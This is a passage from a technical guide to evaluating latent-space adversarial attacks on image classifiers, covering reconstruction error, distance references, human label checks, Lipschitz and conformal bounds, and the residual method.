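The label check can also exclude more images than it keeps. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched the codes of several generative models for images that fool a classifier. One model was a VAE that represents an ImageNet photograph by 512 numbers. After this VAE encoded and decoded 100 photographs of teddy bears, the classifier labelled only 14 correctly. The search fooled the classifier on all 14, so the success rate is 100%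 but covers only 14 of the 100 photographs. The classifier's accuracy is 75%, so reconstruction probably caused most of the 86 exclusions. The sample is also so small that an attack with a true success rate of 81% would succeed on all 14 images about once in 20 tests.

The search needed an average of 13.6 rounds with the VAE, compared with 48.5 with Stable Diffusion, which generated its starting images from text prompts. Maryam and colleagues attribute the difference to the VAE's smoother code space. But reconstruction may also have lowered the classifier's confidence in the 14 remaining images, so that a small further change was enough. With a larger step size, the average fell to 1.4 rounds. The search starts from random changes to the code, so these images needed hardly any optimisation. A tester should therefore record the classifier's score for each reconstruction as well as its label.

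### Measuring from the reconstruction

The raw photograph x, its reconstruction x̂ and the attacked image x_adv form a triangle whose side lengths are the L2 distances between them.

```
                 x_adv
                 / |
             5 /   | 3
             /     |
           x ----- x̂
               4
```

Here reconstruction moves the image by 4 units, and the attack moves it by another 3 at a right angle to the first change. A tester who measures from the reconstruction x̂ reports a distance of 3, although the attacked image is 5 units from the photograph x. The right angle is a reasonable default, because two unrelated changes to an image with many thousands of pixel values are nearly perpendicular. The distance from x would be 7 if the attack continued in the direction of the reconstruction error, and 1 if it moved straight back towards x.

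The distance from x̂ is the right measure of the attack's own contribution, but it doesn't show how closely the attacked image resembles the original photograph, and it makes comparisons with pixel attacks unfair. Na and colleagues compare Latent-HSJA with HSJA, the pixel attack it is based on, but measure only the Latent-HSJA images from the reconstruction. The table gives the resulting LPIPS values.

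| Queries | Gender, Latent-HSJA | Gender, HSJA | Identity, Latent-HSJA | Identity, HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.066 | 0.484 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 3,000 | 0.041 | 0.181 | 0.072 | 0.187 |
| 5,000 | 0.039 | 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

HSJA moves towards the raw photograph, while Latent-HSJA moves towards the reconstruction. If Latent-HSJA reached w_src, the reported distance would be zero, but the image would still differ from the photograph by the reconstruction error.

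The choice of reference matters most where the two attacks have similar LPIPS values. After 20,000 queries against the gender classifier, the values are 0.036 and 0.037, so even a small reconstruction error could put HSJA ahead. After 500 queries the gap is about 0.42, and HSJA's images are still full of visible noise. Na and colleagues claim an advantage only below 5,000 queries. The claim probably holds at the lower end of that range but is less certain near 5,000, where the gap has shrunk to 0.083 for gender and 0.071 for identity. Shaar and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.118 for unattacked reconstructions from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, though on different photographs. LPIPS values can't simply be added, so finding the point where HSJA overtakes would require measuring both attacks' images against the raw photographs.

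Na and colleagues also measure image similarity using features from a face-recognition network, again with the reconstruction as the reference for their own attack. Even so, HSJA has the higher similarity at 10,000 queries, with 0.840 against 0.824 for gender and 0.821 against 0.811 for identity.

Shaar and colleagues measure from the raw photographs, and their attacked images have a PSNR of 22.3 dB. If the attack's change is perpendicular to the reconstruction error, measuring from the reconstructions instead would raise this to about 24.7 dB, close to the 25.0 dB of the pixel attack ILPD. A tester can avoid this problem by measuring every attack from the raw photograph x and separately listing the distance from x to its reconstruction x̂ and from x̂ to the attacked image x_adv.

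Na and colleagues acknowledge that an attacked image is sometimes unusable even when its code is very close to the source's, and they call for a better measure. They also suggest combining Latent-HSJA with a pixel attack, because Latent-HSJA does best early in the search. This could also reduce the reconstruction error, provided the pixel stage moves towards the raw photograph rather than its reconstruction.

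### Whether the image still shows the same thing

Latent-HSJA starts from the target person's face and stops while the victim classifier still labels the image as that person. A human might also recognise the target in the final image, in which case the classifier has made no error. Na and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a side experiment, where they ran the identity classifier on 80,000 random StyleGAN faces and found matches for nearly all 307 identities. They don't consider these faces adversarial, because a face may really resemble the person it is matched to. But they did not ask people to judge the attacked images.

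Attacks on gender classifiers have the same weakness. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their attack removed some men's beards and made some women's faces more masculine. If the classifier's output changes after such an edit, the new output may be correct for the edited face.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, separates three requirements that testers often merge. People must give the attacked image the same label as the original, the victim model must label it differently than people do, and it must look to people about as unmodified as real photographs do. These requirements apply only if the victim model labels the original correctly and the original has exactly one correct label. If the original could have several correct labels, an attack on a photograph of a dog with a ball could count as successful when the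 model labels it "ball".

#### Asking people for the class

Song and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and took the majority vote of five workers as each image's true class. Workers chose from all possible labels or clicked "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. To check the method, the researchers also had workers label real handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

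Song and colleagues kept only digits that the classifier mislabelled, so without human raters the success rate would have been 100%. Counting only digits that the raters assigned to the intended class reduced it to 86.6% for one classifier and to the 88.8% given earlier for another. For images meant to show a 1, it fell to 48.3% and 57.3%. All five raters agreed on only about half of the images, which suggests that one rater per image would not be enough.

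They tested realism separately by pairing each generated digit with a real one and asking people which was synthetic. People chose correctly 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two classifiers; guessing would give 50%. Most of the digits were recognisable as the intended number, but people could often tell they were artificial.

Maryam and colleagues found larger losses with photographs. Two people rated each image, and for ImageNet they chose among the expected class, eight classes that the classifier often predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". With the smaller step size, the search through Stable Diffusion's codes produced 86 images intended as teddy bears that the classifier got wrong. The raters agreed that 79 showed a real object but judged only 39 to be teddy bears. Without the label check, a tester would have reported more than twice as many errors as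 the raters confirmed.

Software can't easily replace the raters. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared automated validity checks with human judgement. Maryam and colleagues cite it in deciding not to use such checks. The checks test whether an image resembles their training data, but not whether it has kept its label.

#### Asking people whether an image was modified

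In the user study by Shaar and colleagues, described earlier, eight participants judged only whether each image was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be original, compared with 19.0% of images from Latent Transfer Attack. These answers don't show whether the images kept their class, because a heavily processed photograph can still clearly show a dog, and a dog's breed can change without any visible flaw in the picture. The study also had no unattacked reconstructions, so it is unclear whether participants noticed the changes made by the attack or those made by the autoencoder. If they had judged only 40% of such reconstructions to be original, for example, the autoencoder would account for most of the drop from 91.5% to 19.0%.

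Poursaeed and colleagues did include a comparison with unattacked generated images in their study of scenes, cars and cats. People judged 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN images to be real, compared with 74.3% after an attack on the generator's noise inputs and 70.8% after an attack on its style variables. The attacks therefore lowered the rate by at most four percentage points. In a separate class check, with three workers per image, 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended class. This check did not cover the altered faces, whose labels are most in doubt.

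A small study may miss a difference between real and attacked images, so finding none isn't enough to show that people can't see an attack. Fazlija and colleagues instead test whether the average ratings of real and attacked images are equivalent, meaning that they differ by at most 0.2 on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). None of the six attacks passed, including DiffAttack, the least visible attack in the study by Shaar and colleagues.

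### A label check that includes reconstructions

A tester can show people three versions of each photograph (raw, reconstructed and attacked) to separate the pipeline's effect on the label from the attack's. The reconstructed versions can come from the reconstruction-only control. The raw versions show how often people disagree with the dataset's labels before the photographs are altered.

Raters should not know which version they are seeing, or that the study involves an attack. Each person should see only one version of a photograph, because someone who has seen the clear original may recognise the object in a damaged copy. The tester can do this with three lists that each contain every photograph once, with a third of the photographs in each version. With 200 photographs and five raters per image, the study needs 3,000 judgements, or 30 people who rate 100 images each. Participants in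 the studies by Fazlija and colleagues rated 106 images in about 18 minutes.

The tester should ask raters what the image shows. The options should include the true class, the wrong labels the victim model gave, a few similar classes, "something else" and "can't tell". Raters can only agree with the victim model if its labels are among the options. All three versions of a photograph should have the same options, since a different list could reveal which version the rater is seeing. If the tester also wants to know whether the changes are visible, they should ask other people, because looking for signs of editing may affect how someone identifies the object.

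To exclude unreliable answers, Fazlija and colleagues test participants for colour blindness, check that they understand the task and insert six attention checks, such as images with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. They exclude anyone who fails two or more attention checks. The tester should set the exclusion rules and the rule for tied votes before seeing the results.

Suppose the victim mislabels 160 of 200 attacked images, an apparent success rate of 80%. The table shows how many of these 160 photographs keep their label according to most raters. For simplicity, a label lost in one version never returns in the next.

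| Version | Class confirmed by raters | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw photograph | 156 | 4 |
| Reconstruction | 148 | 8 |
| Attacked image | 132 | 16 |

The victim made a confirmed error on 132 of the 200 photographs, so the success rate falls to 66%. Without the reconstructions, the tester would have attributed 24 lost labels to the attack instead of 16. The pipeline lost 8 labels out of 156, or 5%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

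Most people can't name the breed of a dog or read a chest X-ray, so the label check for such classes needs experts or example images of each class. For face recognition, raters could compare the test image with other photographs of the source and target persons and choose which of them it shows, or neither. This would show whether an image from Latent-HSJA fools only the classifier or also looks like the target to people.

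## Bounding the total change from the raw image

A tester who has the raw photograph x can measure its distance to the saved x_adv, in the norm used for the test's budget ε. If the distance is at most ε, and the victim labels x correctly but x_adv wrongly, then x_adv is a valid norm-bounded adversarial example. This holds even if the reconstruction alone caused the error, because an unattacked reconstruction that stays within the budget and that the victim mislabels is also an adversarial example. Comparing attacks, however, requires knowing whether the attack or the reconstruction caused the error.

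Bounds are useful when nobody can measure the total change from the raw image. Someone planning a test wants to know, before running any attack, how much of the budget an autoencoder will use. An outside reviewer may have the reconstructions and the attacked images but not the raw photographs, because a licence or privacy rules forbid sharing them. A claim about new images also has to cover photographs the tester has never seen.

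### The triangle bound

The total change is the sum of the attack's change and the reconstruction error, and the norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms:

‖x_adv − x‖ ≤ ‖x_adv − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖

In the four-pixel example, the L∞ distances are 0.02 for the attack and 0.10 for the reconstruction, and the total distance is exactly their sum, 0.12. In the L2 norm, the bound is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, but the total distance is 0.204 because the two changes are perpendicular.

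The same inequality also shows that the total change is at least ‖x̂ − x‖ − ‖x_adv − x̂‖, which is 0.08 for the strip in the L∞ norm. A reviewer who knows only these two distances can therefore tell that the attacked strip exceeds a budget of 0.05.

RMS errors satisfy the triangle inequality, so a tester who has PSNR values should convert them to RMS errors before adding. LPIPS sums squared feature differences and doesn't satisfy the inequality, but its square root does. If reconstruction changes an image by an LPIPS of 0.12 and the attack then changes the reconstruction by 0.04, the LPIPS between the raw image and the final one can be as high as (√0.12 + √0.04)² = 0.30, almost twice the sum of 0.16.

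To limit the attack's change before decoding anything, the tester needs the decoder's Lipschitz constant L, the most by which the decoder can stretch the distance between two codes. With z = E(x), the bound becomes

‖x_adv − x‖ ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖

The strip's decoder writes each code number twice, so L = √2 in the L2 norm. The attack moved the code by 0.028 and the image by √2 × 0.028 ≈ 0.04.

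Suppose a test on 256 × 256 colour images has an L2 budget of 20, and the decoder has L = 2. The table splits this budget for three photographs.

| Reconstruction error (L2) | Same error as PSNR | Left for the attack | Largest code change | Left if the two changes are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37.4 dB | 14 | 7 | 19.1 |
| 12 | 31.4 dB | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 26.9 dB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second photograph reconstructs about as well as ImageNet photographs do with FLUX.1's autoencoder. To guarantee that the total change stays within 20 units, the attack must be limited to 8, although it could probably use 16, since the reconstruction error and the attack's change are usually nearly perpendicular. The third photograph's error is typical of Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder and uses up the whole budget. An attack on that photograph could still stay within the budget by moving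 back towards x, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

An L∞ budget is much harder to split between the reconstruction and the attack. If errors are normally distributed, the largest error in an image of this size is typically about 4.6 times the RMS error. The autoencoder would then need a PSNR of about 37 dB to keep the reconstruction alone within 16/255, but most measurements of FLUX.1's autoencoder give 31 to 33 dB. In one test, enlarging the photograph before encoding it raised that autoencoder's PSNR to 41.5 dB, which might leave some room for an attack.

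### Finding a decoder's Lipschitz constant

The simplest upper bound multiplies the norms of the decoder's layers. *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* (2025) writes it as

L ≤ ∏ ‖W_ℓ‖ · L_σℓ

where ‖W_ℓ‖ is the most that layer ℓ's weights can stretch any input and L_σℓ is the Lipschitz constant of its activation function. The product is often far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches may be one that the next layer shrinks. If the first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse, the product is 4, but the two layers together change nothing.

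Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, bound L over a small box of codes. They compute, layer by layer, a set that contains every value the layer can take, then work backwards to find a set that contains every gradient the decoder can have in that box. The largest gradient in this final set gives the bound. The sets are zonotopes, which are shapes with parallel opposite faces. Linear layers map zonotopes exactly, so only the nonlinear steps make the sets larger than necessary. Computing L exactly is NP-hard for ordinary networks, so no known method does it efficiently for large ones.

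The new bounds limit the L1 change in the image, which is the sum of all absolute pixel changes, relative to the largest change in any code number. Each code number may change by up to 0.05. For a small VAE trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the average bound is 681, which gives a usable limit of 681 × 0.05 = 34 on the total change, or 0.043 per pixel. An older method, Fast-Lip, gives a bound of 6,300 for the same network, or 0.40 per pixel. For a fully connected GAN trained on the same digits, the new bound is 15.5 million, which allows a total change of 775,000, or about 990 per pixel.

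An L1 bound also holds for the L2 and L∞ norms, because neither can exceed the sum of all changes, but it is a loose bound on them. For example, a limit of 34 on the largest change to a pixel is useless when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Jordan and Dimakis tested decoders for images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) estimates Lipschitz constants only for fully connected VAEs because of the computation required.

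Ordinary training doesn't keep L small. *Ensuring Topological Data-Structure Preservation under Autoencoder Compression due to Latent Space Regularization* (2023) warns that a decoder's local constant may in general be unbounded. With the usual layers, the constant is finite on a bounded region of codes, but it may be enormous. Someone who trains an autoencoder for a test can limit it. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) builds the encoder and decoder with constants fixed in advance. *Variational Autoencoders* finds that adding more noise to the codes during training softly limits the decoder's constant, because the decoder has to give similar images for all the noisy versions of a code.

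For a large pretrained decoder, a tester can estimate the sensitivity at one code. The Jacobian J is the table of how fast each pixel value changes with each code number, and its largest singular value is the greatest stretch in any direction. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds the largest singular values without storing J. It only needs the product of J with chosen directions v, which the tester can approximate by decoding two nearby codes:

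J v ≈ [D(z + hv) − D(z − hv)] / 2h

This is an estimate for very small changes and no guarantee, because the decoder may be more sensitive a short distance away.

How much the image changes depends on the direction of the change in the code as well as its size. If J is the decoder's Jacobian and C is the covariance matrix of small, zero-mean random errors in the code, the average squared change in the image is approximately tr(JᵀJC). *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) uses a relation of this kind to explain why equally accurate codes can produce different pixel errors. If a code has 100 numbers and the decoder stretches one direction tenfold while leaving lengths in the other 99 unchanged, a random step of length 1 moves the image by about 1.4, but a step of the same length in the sensitive direction moves it by 10. A tester who judges a decoder's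 sensitivity from random changes to the code will therefore underestimate what an attack can do with a change of the same size.

Decoders also differ greatly in how sensitive they are to changes in the code. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes the decoder of one representation autoencoder as exceptionally sensitive, with noise of only 0.1 in the code causing visible artefacts. A limit on the code change that suits one autoencoder may be far too loose for another, so a published limit is hard to interpret without the decoder's sensitivity or the resulting pixel distances.

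### Checking an L∞ budget from the PSNR

A reader who has only a paper's average PSNR can still check whether the attack kept to its stated budget. If every pixel value changes by at most ε, every squared change is at most ε², and so is their mean. On a scale from 0 to 1, and with the PSNR measured from the raw image, this gives

PSNR ≥ 10 · log₁₀(1/ε²) = 20 · log₁₀(1/ε)

| L∞ budget | Lowest possible PSNR |
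|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.05 dB |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB |

Any image below the minimum exceeds the budget. If the average over a set of images is below the minimum, at least one image in the set exceeds the budget.

Latent Transfer Attack has a stated budget of 16/255, but its average PSNR with ResNet-50 as the surrogate is 22.26 dB, which is too low for that budget. Shaar and colleagues report 21.99 dB with ResNet-152 and only 18.75 dB with VGG-16, the surrogate that gives the highest success rate. The pixel attacks in their comparison all have high enough averages, between 24.9 and 27.8 dB.

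The average PSNR also gives a minimum for the share of images that exceed the budget. PSNR can't be negative on this scale, and every image within the budget has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB. An average of 22.26 dB therefore means that at least 7% of the images are over the budget, and an average of 18.75 dB means at least 22% are. If no image were below 15 dB, these minimums would rise to 20% and 59%. The true share is probably close to 100%, because the reconstruction error alone has an RMS of about 0.05 and will usually exceed 16/255 (about 0.063) at some pixel.

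An image can pass the PSNR test and still exceed the L∞ budget. Changing a single value in a 256 × 256 colour image from 0 to 1 gives a PSNR of 52.9 dB, although the L∞ change is the largest possible. The unattacked reconstructions pass at 25.98 dB, even though most of them probably exceed 16/255 somewhere. The average PSNR can also pass when some individual images fail. For an L2 budget, an image's PSNR is enough to check whether it stays within the limit, because PSNR determines the RMS error and therefore the L2 distance.

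### Soft penalties and hard projection

Latent Transfer Attack can exceed its budget because it treats the budget as a cost. From the surrogate's classification loss, which it tries to raise, it subtracts

10 · average of max(0, |x_adv − x| − ε)

over all pixel values. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class. It has no upper limit, so the attack can always outweigh the penalty. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the loss by 2.3, which pays for an average excess of 0.23 per pixel value, or 59 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A single value that is 0.5 over the limit adds only 0.000025 to the penalty in a 256 × 256 image, although one such value is enough to break an L∞ budget.

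The penalty has little effect. When Shaar and colleagues added it to the plain optimisation of the code, the PSNR rose by less than 0.4 dB and the success rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Smoothing the change to the code limited the size of the attack far more. When they varied ε from 4/255 to 32/255, the average success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%. They conclude that smaller budgets can give comparable transfer, but these results don't show that the attack succeeds within budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, because even the unattacked reconstructions fail the PSNR test for those values. If the attack had been forced to stay within its budget, its success rate would almost certainly have depended on ε.

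Pixel attacks usually enforce the budget by projection: after each step, they move every value that is too far from x back to the nearest allowed value, x − ε or x + ε. Shaar and colleagues give two reasons against projection. Clipping the decoded image and encoding it again would not preserve the structure of the code, and clipping the code itself has no principled connection to a limit on pixels. A Lipschitz constant would provide that connection, but for current decoders it would probably be too loose to leave a useful attack.

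A tester can instead clip the final image and run the victim on the result. With a budget of 0.05, clipping turns the attacked strip (0.32, 0.32, 0.78, 0.78) into (0.25, 0.35, 0.85, 0.75). The third pixel now exceeds the first by 0.60, which is above the victim's threshold of 0.55, so the victim labels the strip correctly again and the attack fails. Clipping also moves the strip outside the decoder's range, and in a real test it may remove some of the smoothness that helped the attack transfer. If the search includes the clipping step, the attack can adapt to it. If the tester prefers a soft penalty, any final image over the budget should count as a failed attack.

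### A bound for photographs nobody has tested

A tester can use the reconstruction errors of past photographs to bound the error of a new one. Suppose the tester reconstructs 999 calibration photographs and sorts their errors. If a new photograph comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 1,000 when added to the list. The probability is therefore at least 95% that its rank is 950 or lower, which means its error is no larger than the 950th smallest calibration error.

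This is conformal prediction, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys as a way to get practical safety guarantees for autonomous systems. With n calibration images and a permitted failure rate δ, the limit is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The errors can have any distribution, but the images must be exchangeable, which means that every order of the old and new images is equally likely. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) stresses that the guarantee holds for a finite sample, so the tester doesn't need to assume that n is large. A finite 95% limit requires at least 19 images, and with exactly 19 it is the largest error.

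The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. For a particular set of 999 images, the share of new photographs under the limit is typically between 93.6% and 96.4%. With 19 images, about one set in 20 gives a limit that covers less than 86% of new photographs.

A 95% limit for one new photograph also doesn't cover a whole batch, since about ten of 200 new photographs will exceed it on average. To be 95% sure that a limit covers all 200, the tester can set it at the largest of 3,800 calibration errors. The largest of all 4,000 errors, calibration and new combined, then has a 95% chance of being in the calibration set.

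The calibration images have to match the test images in size, preprocessing and type. Reconstruction errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs are a poor guide to errors on scanned documents. If the tester drops photographs whose reconstructions the victim model mislabels, the same filter has to be applied to the calibration set. If an attacker chooses photographs because they reconstruct badly, the assumption that the calibration set represents the test images fails altogether.

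*Posterior-Variance-Based Error Quantification for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) calculates a separate upper limit for the error at each pixel, which can show where a reconstruction is unreliable. But if each limit holds with 95% probability, the errors in about 9,800 of the 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image may still exceed their limits on average. For an L∞ budget, the tester should instead record the largest error in each calibration image and rank those errors.

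The triangle bound extends the guarantee to attacked images. If q is the calibrated limit on the reconstruction error and the tester keeps the attacked image within r of x̂, the total change for a new photograph is at most q + r with at least 95% probability, whichever attack is used. The tester could also run one attack on all the calibration photographs and rank the total distances. This avoids the slack in the triangle bound, but the resulting limit would hold only for that attack with the same settings. At 38 seconds per image, Latent Transfer Attack would take about 10.6 hours for 999 photographs.

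A worst-case bound would cover badly chosen photographs too. In *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, Böing, Roy and colleagues translate an autoencoder and a region of possible inputs into logical formulas. A solver then either finds an input whose reconstruction error exceeds a given threshold or proves that there is none. They repeatedly halve the interval between a threshold that fails and one that holds until they know the worst error to within 0.025.

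They did this for time series of 35 values with a 5-number code, and acknowledge that the method doesn't scale even to small benchmark images. In 12 regions, the largest error among randomly sampled inputs was 60% to 87% of the worst case that the solver found. The largest error in a calibration set is likewise no guide to how large an error a deliberate search could find.

### Learned perturbation sets

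A limit on pixel changes describes some acceptable changes poorly. Changing the angle of a lamp can alter every pixel in a picture of a room without changing what the picture shows. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the permitted changes from pairs of images, such as the same scene under two lights. They then apply the limit to a code that describes the change, rather than to the pixels.

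Their model is a conditional VAE, whose decoder g receives both the code and the original image. From the original alone, a network predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each code number. The permitted set contains every image

g(z, original), where z = μ + σu and ‖u‖ ≤ ε

The decoder doesn't have to rebuild the original image from a small code, so it avoids much of the usual blur. It can still fail to reproduce a real change exactly, so a form of reconstruction error remains.

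Two theorems relate this error to the training objective. They assume that the encoder and the network that predicts μ and σ output normal distributions in which the code numbers are independent. They also assume that training has brought the average squared reconstruction error below some value S, and that the KL divergence between the two distributions is below a known limit for each code number.

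The first theorem guarantees that the permitted set contains a good approximation of the changed image. Suppose a ball around the encoder's mean holds a share 1 − α of the probability. Then at least one code in the ball has a squared error of at most S/(1 − α), because if every code in it had a larger error, the average over all codes would exceed S. For example, if S = 4 and the ball holds 80% of the probability, some code in it has a squared error of at most 5. If ε is large enough, the KL limit ensures that this code is also in the permitted set.

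The second theorem bounds the average squared error over the permitted set by S/(1 − α) times a constant H. Because H grows exponentially with the KL limits, this bound can be very loose.

Neither theorem limits the error on the worst image in the set, and an attack searches for the codes that produce such images. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function that is zero except for a spike of height 100, which can be so narrow that the average error is below 0.01.

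In all three cases, the paper compares the decoder's output with the actual changed image. The first row of the table covers 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, on the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The other rows cover changes in lighting. All values are mean squared errors per pixel. The paper's detailed table appears to swap the headings of the last two measures for the lighting rows, so the order here follows its summary.

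| Permitted changes | Closest image found | Average image | Most distant image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions, 32 × 32 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting, 125 × 187 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |
| Lighting, 250 × 375 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.27 |
| Lighting, 500 × 750 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.33 |

The closest image gets only slightly worse as the resolution rises, while the most distant one gets much worse. A 50-step search found the distant images, so even worse ones may exist. Distant images aren't necessarily faults, because a set that includes both bright and dark versions of a room has to contain images far from any one of them. But at the full radius, the lighting attacks began to cast dark shadows over parts of the scene. A tester therefore can't assume that every image in the set shows a realistic change, and still needs to apply the label check to attacks within a learned set.

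### When the victim's margin rules out reconstruction as the cause

A distance bound doesn't show what caused an error. Two reconstructions can be equally far from the raw image and affect the victim in opposite ways. The strip's actual reconstruction, (0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8), is 0.10 from x in the L∞ norm and lowers the difference between the third and first pixels from 0.70 to 0.50. The strip (0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 0.6) is also 0.10 from x but raises the difference to 0.90. With the threshold at 0.55, the victim mislabels only the actual reconstruction. Even a tiny reconstruction error can change the label of an image close to the boundary.

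What is missing is the victim's margin, which is how far its score for the correct label is above the point where the label would change. If a change of size d can lower the margin by at most K · d, no image closer to x than

R = margin / K

can have a different label. R is a certified radius. As Jordan and Dimakis point out, researchers have often used an upper bound on a classifier's Lipschitz constant to guarantee robustness in this way. If the reconstruction error is smaller than R, the victim must give x̂ the same label as x, so reconstruction alone can't have caused the error.

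For the strip, the difference between two pixels can fall by at most twice the L∞ change, so K = 2. With the threshold at 0.55, the margin is 0.15 and R is 0.075. The reconstruction error of 0.10 is larger than R, so there is no guarantee, and the victim does mislabel x̂. With the threshold at 0.48, the margin is 0.22 and R is 0.11, which is larger than the error, so reconstruction cannot be the sole cause of a mislabel. As the first section showed, it can still account for most of the fall in the score, but it can lower the score by at most K · ‖x̂ − x‖.

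When the tester can run the victim on x̂, the reconstruction-only control gives the label directly. A certified radius is useful when the encoder draws random codes, because one control run tests only one possible reconstruction, while the radius covers every reconstruction within it. It can also cover new photographs if R exceeds the calibrated limit on their reconstruction error.

Current certificates are usually too small for this. Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds normal noise of spread σ to many copies of an image, classifies them and takes the most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p > 1/2, the certified L2 radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With the settings that Wong and Kolter use, 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ even if every copy gets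 the same label. To cover an L2 reconstruction error of 12, the noise would need a spread of 3.75 on pixel values that only range from 0 to 1, which would hide nearly all of the photograph. For a 32 × 32 image with an RMS error of 0.01, the L2 error is only 0.55, so noise with a spread of 0.25 could be enough. The certificate also applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, which may differ from the original victim's label.

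Wong and Kolter add the noise to the code. With a spread of 1.22, they certify the correct label for 66.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at a code radius of 2.7, but only 15.3% at 3.9. These certificates cover attacks on the code, which change one decoded image into another, but not the change from the raw image to its reconstruction.

Calibrating the victim's score avoids the need for a certificate. In *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024) similarly calibrate a clinical measurement derived from reconstructed medical scans, and they find the resulting bounds easier to interpret than bounds on pixels. In an adversarial test, the tester would record how much reconstruction lowers the victim's margin on each of 999 photographs and take the 950th smallest drop, t. The probability that a new photograph's margin drops by more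 than t is then at most 5%, so the probability that a new photograph starts with a margin above t and loses its correct label through reconstruction alone is also at most 5%.

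## Removing reconstruction error from the comparison

A bound limits the reconstruction error but leaves it in the test. A tester can also remove the error by ensuring that an unaltered code decodes to the unaltered image. Ways to do this include adding only the change in the decoder's output to the raw image, using an exactly invertible model, or testing on images that the decoder produced.

### The residual method

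The residual method decodes both the altered code and the original one, then adds the difference to the raw image:

x_adv = x + D(z′) − D(E(x))

If the attack leaves the code alone, z′ = E(x) and the last two terms cancel:

x_adv = x + D(E(x)) − D(E(x)) = x

For any other code z′, the output differs from the raw photograph by D(z′) − x̂, which is the change due to the attack alone. The attack can therefore use the whole perturbation budget. The reconstruction-only control is no longer needed, because the unattacked image is now the raw photograph.

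In the four-pixel example, the attack moved the code from (0.3, 0.8) to (0.32, 0.78). With the residual method, this gives x_adv = (0.22, 0.42, 0.88, 0.68). The third pixel exceeds the first by 0.66, which is above the victim's threshold of 0.55, so the victim labels the strip correctly and the attack no longer succeeds. Fooling the victim takes a larger step, for example to (0.38, 0.72), which gives (0.28, 0.48, 0.82, 0.62) and a difference of 0.54. The largest pixel change is then 0.08, which exceeds the budget of 0.05.

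The terms cancel only if both decodings use the same settings, including any random draws and denoising steps.

Adding the change to x can still push pixel values outside the valid range. For example, a raw pixel of 0.98 with a change of +0.05 gives 1.03, which the software has to clip to 1. Clipping never moves the image further from x, since x is valid, but it can remove part of the attack, especially in a white sky or a black background. The search should therefore clip every image before the victim classifies it.

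Large changes cause a different problem, which is easier to see with the terms in another order:

x_adv = D(z′) + (x − x̂)

The bracket contains the detail that the autoencoder lost, which stays where it was in the raw image. If an attack turns a head, the coarse shape of the face moves but the pores and individual hairs do not. In the strip, an attack that swaps the two halves changes the code to (0.8, 0.3), and the residual method gives (0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2). If the detail had moved with the halves, the result would have been (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4).

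The attacked image also usually lies outside the decoder's range. The strip (0.22, 0.42, 0.88, 0.68) has no matching pairs, so this decoder can't produce it. A tester who uses the residual method therefore can't argue that the image must look natural because it came from a generative model.

### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine and colleagues built Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), their May 2026 decision-based attack, around the residual method. LGC encodes a photograph, moves the code in a random direction until the victim model's label changes, and then finds the decision boundary by repeated halving. To estimate which way the boundary faces, it tries small random changes to the code and averages their directions, counting each as positive if the victim model misclassifies the resulting image and negative if it doesn't.

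The attack next searches along a semicircle between the original code and the current boundary point. No point on this semicircle is further from the original code than the boundary point, so each round can only bring the code closer. But a closer code doesn't guarantee a smaller change in the image. Every image LGC submits to the victim is a clipped residual image, so the search already allows for clipping.

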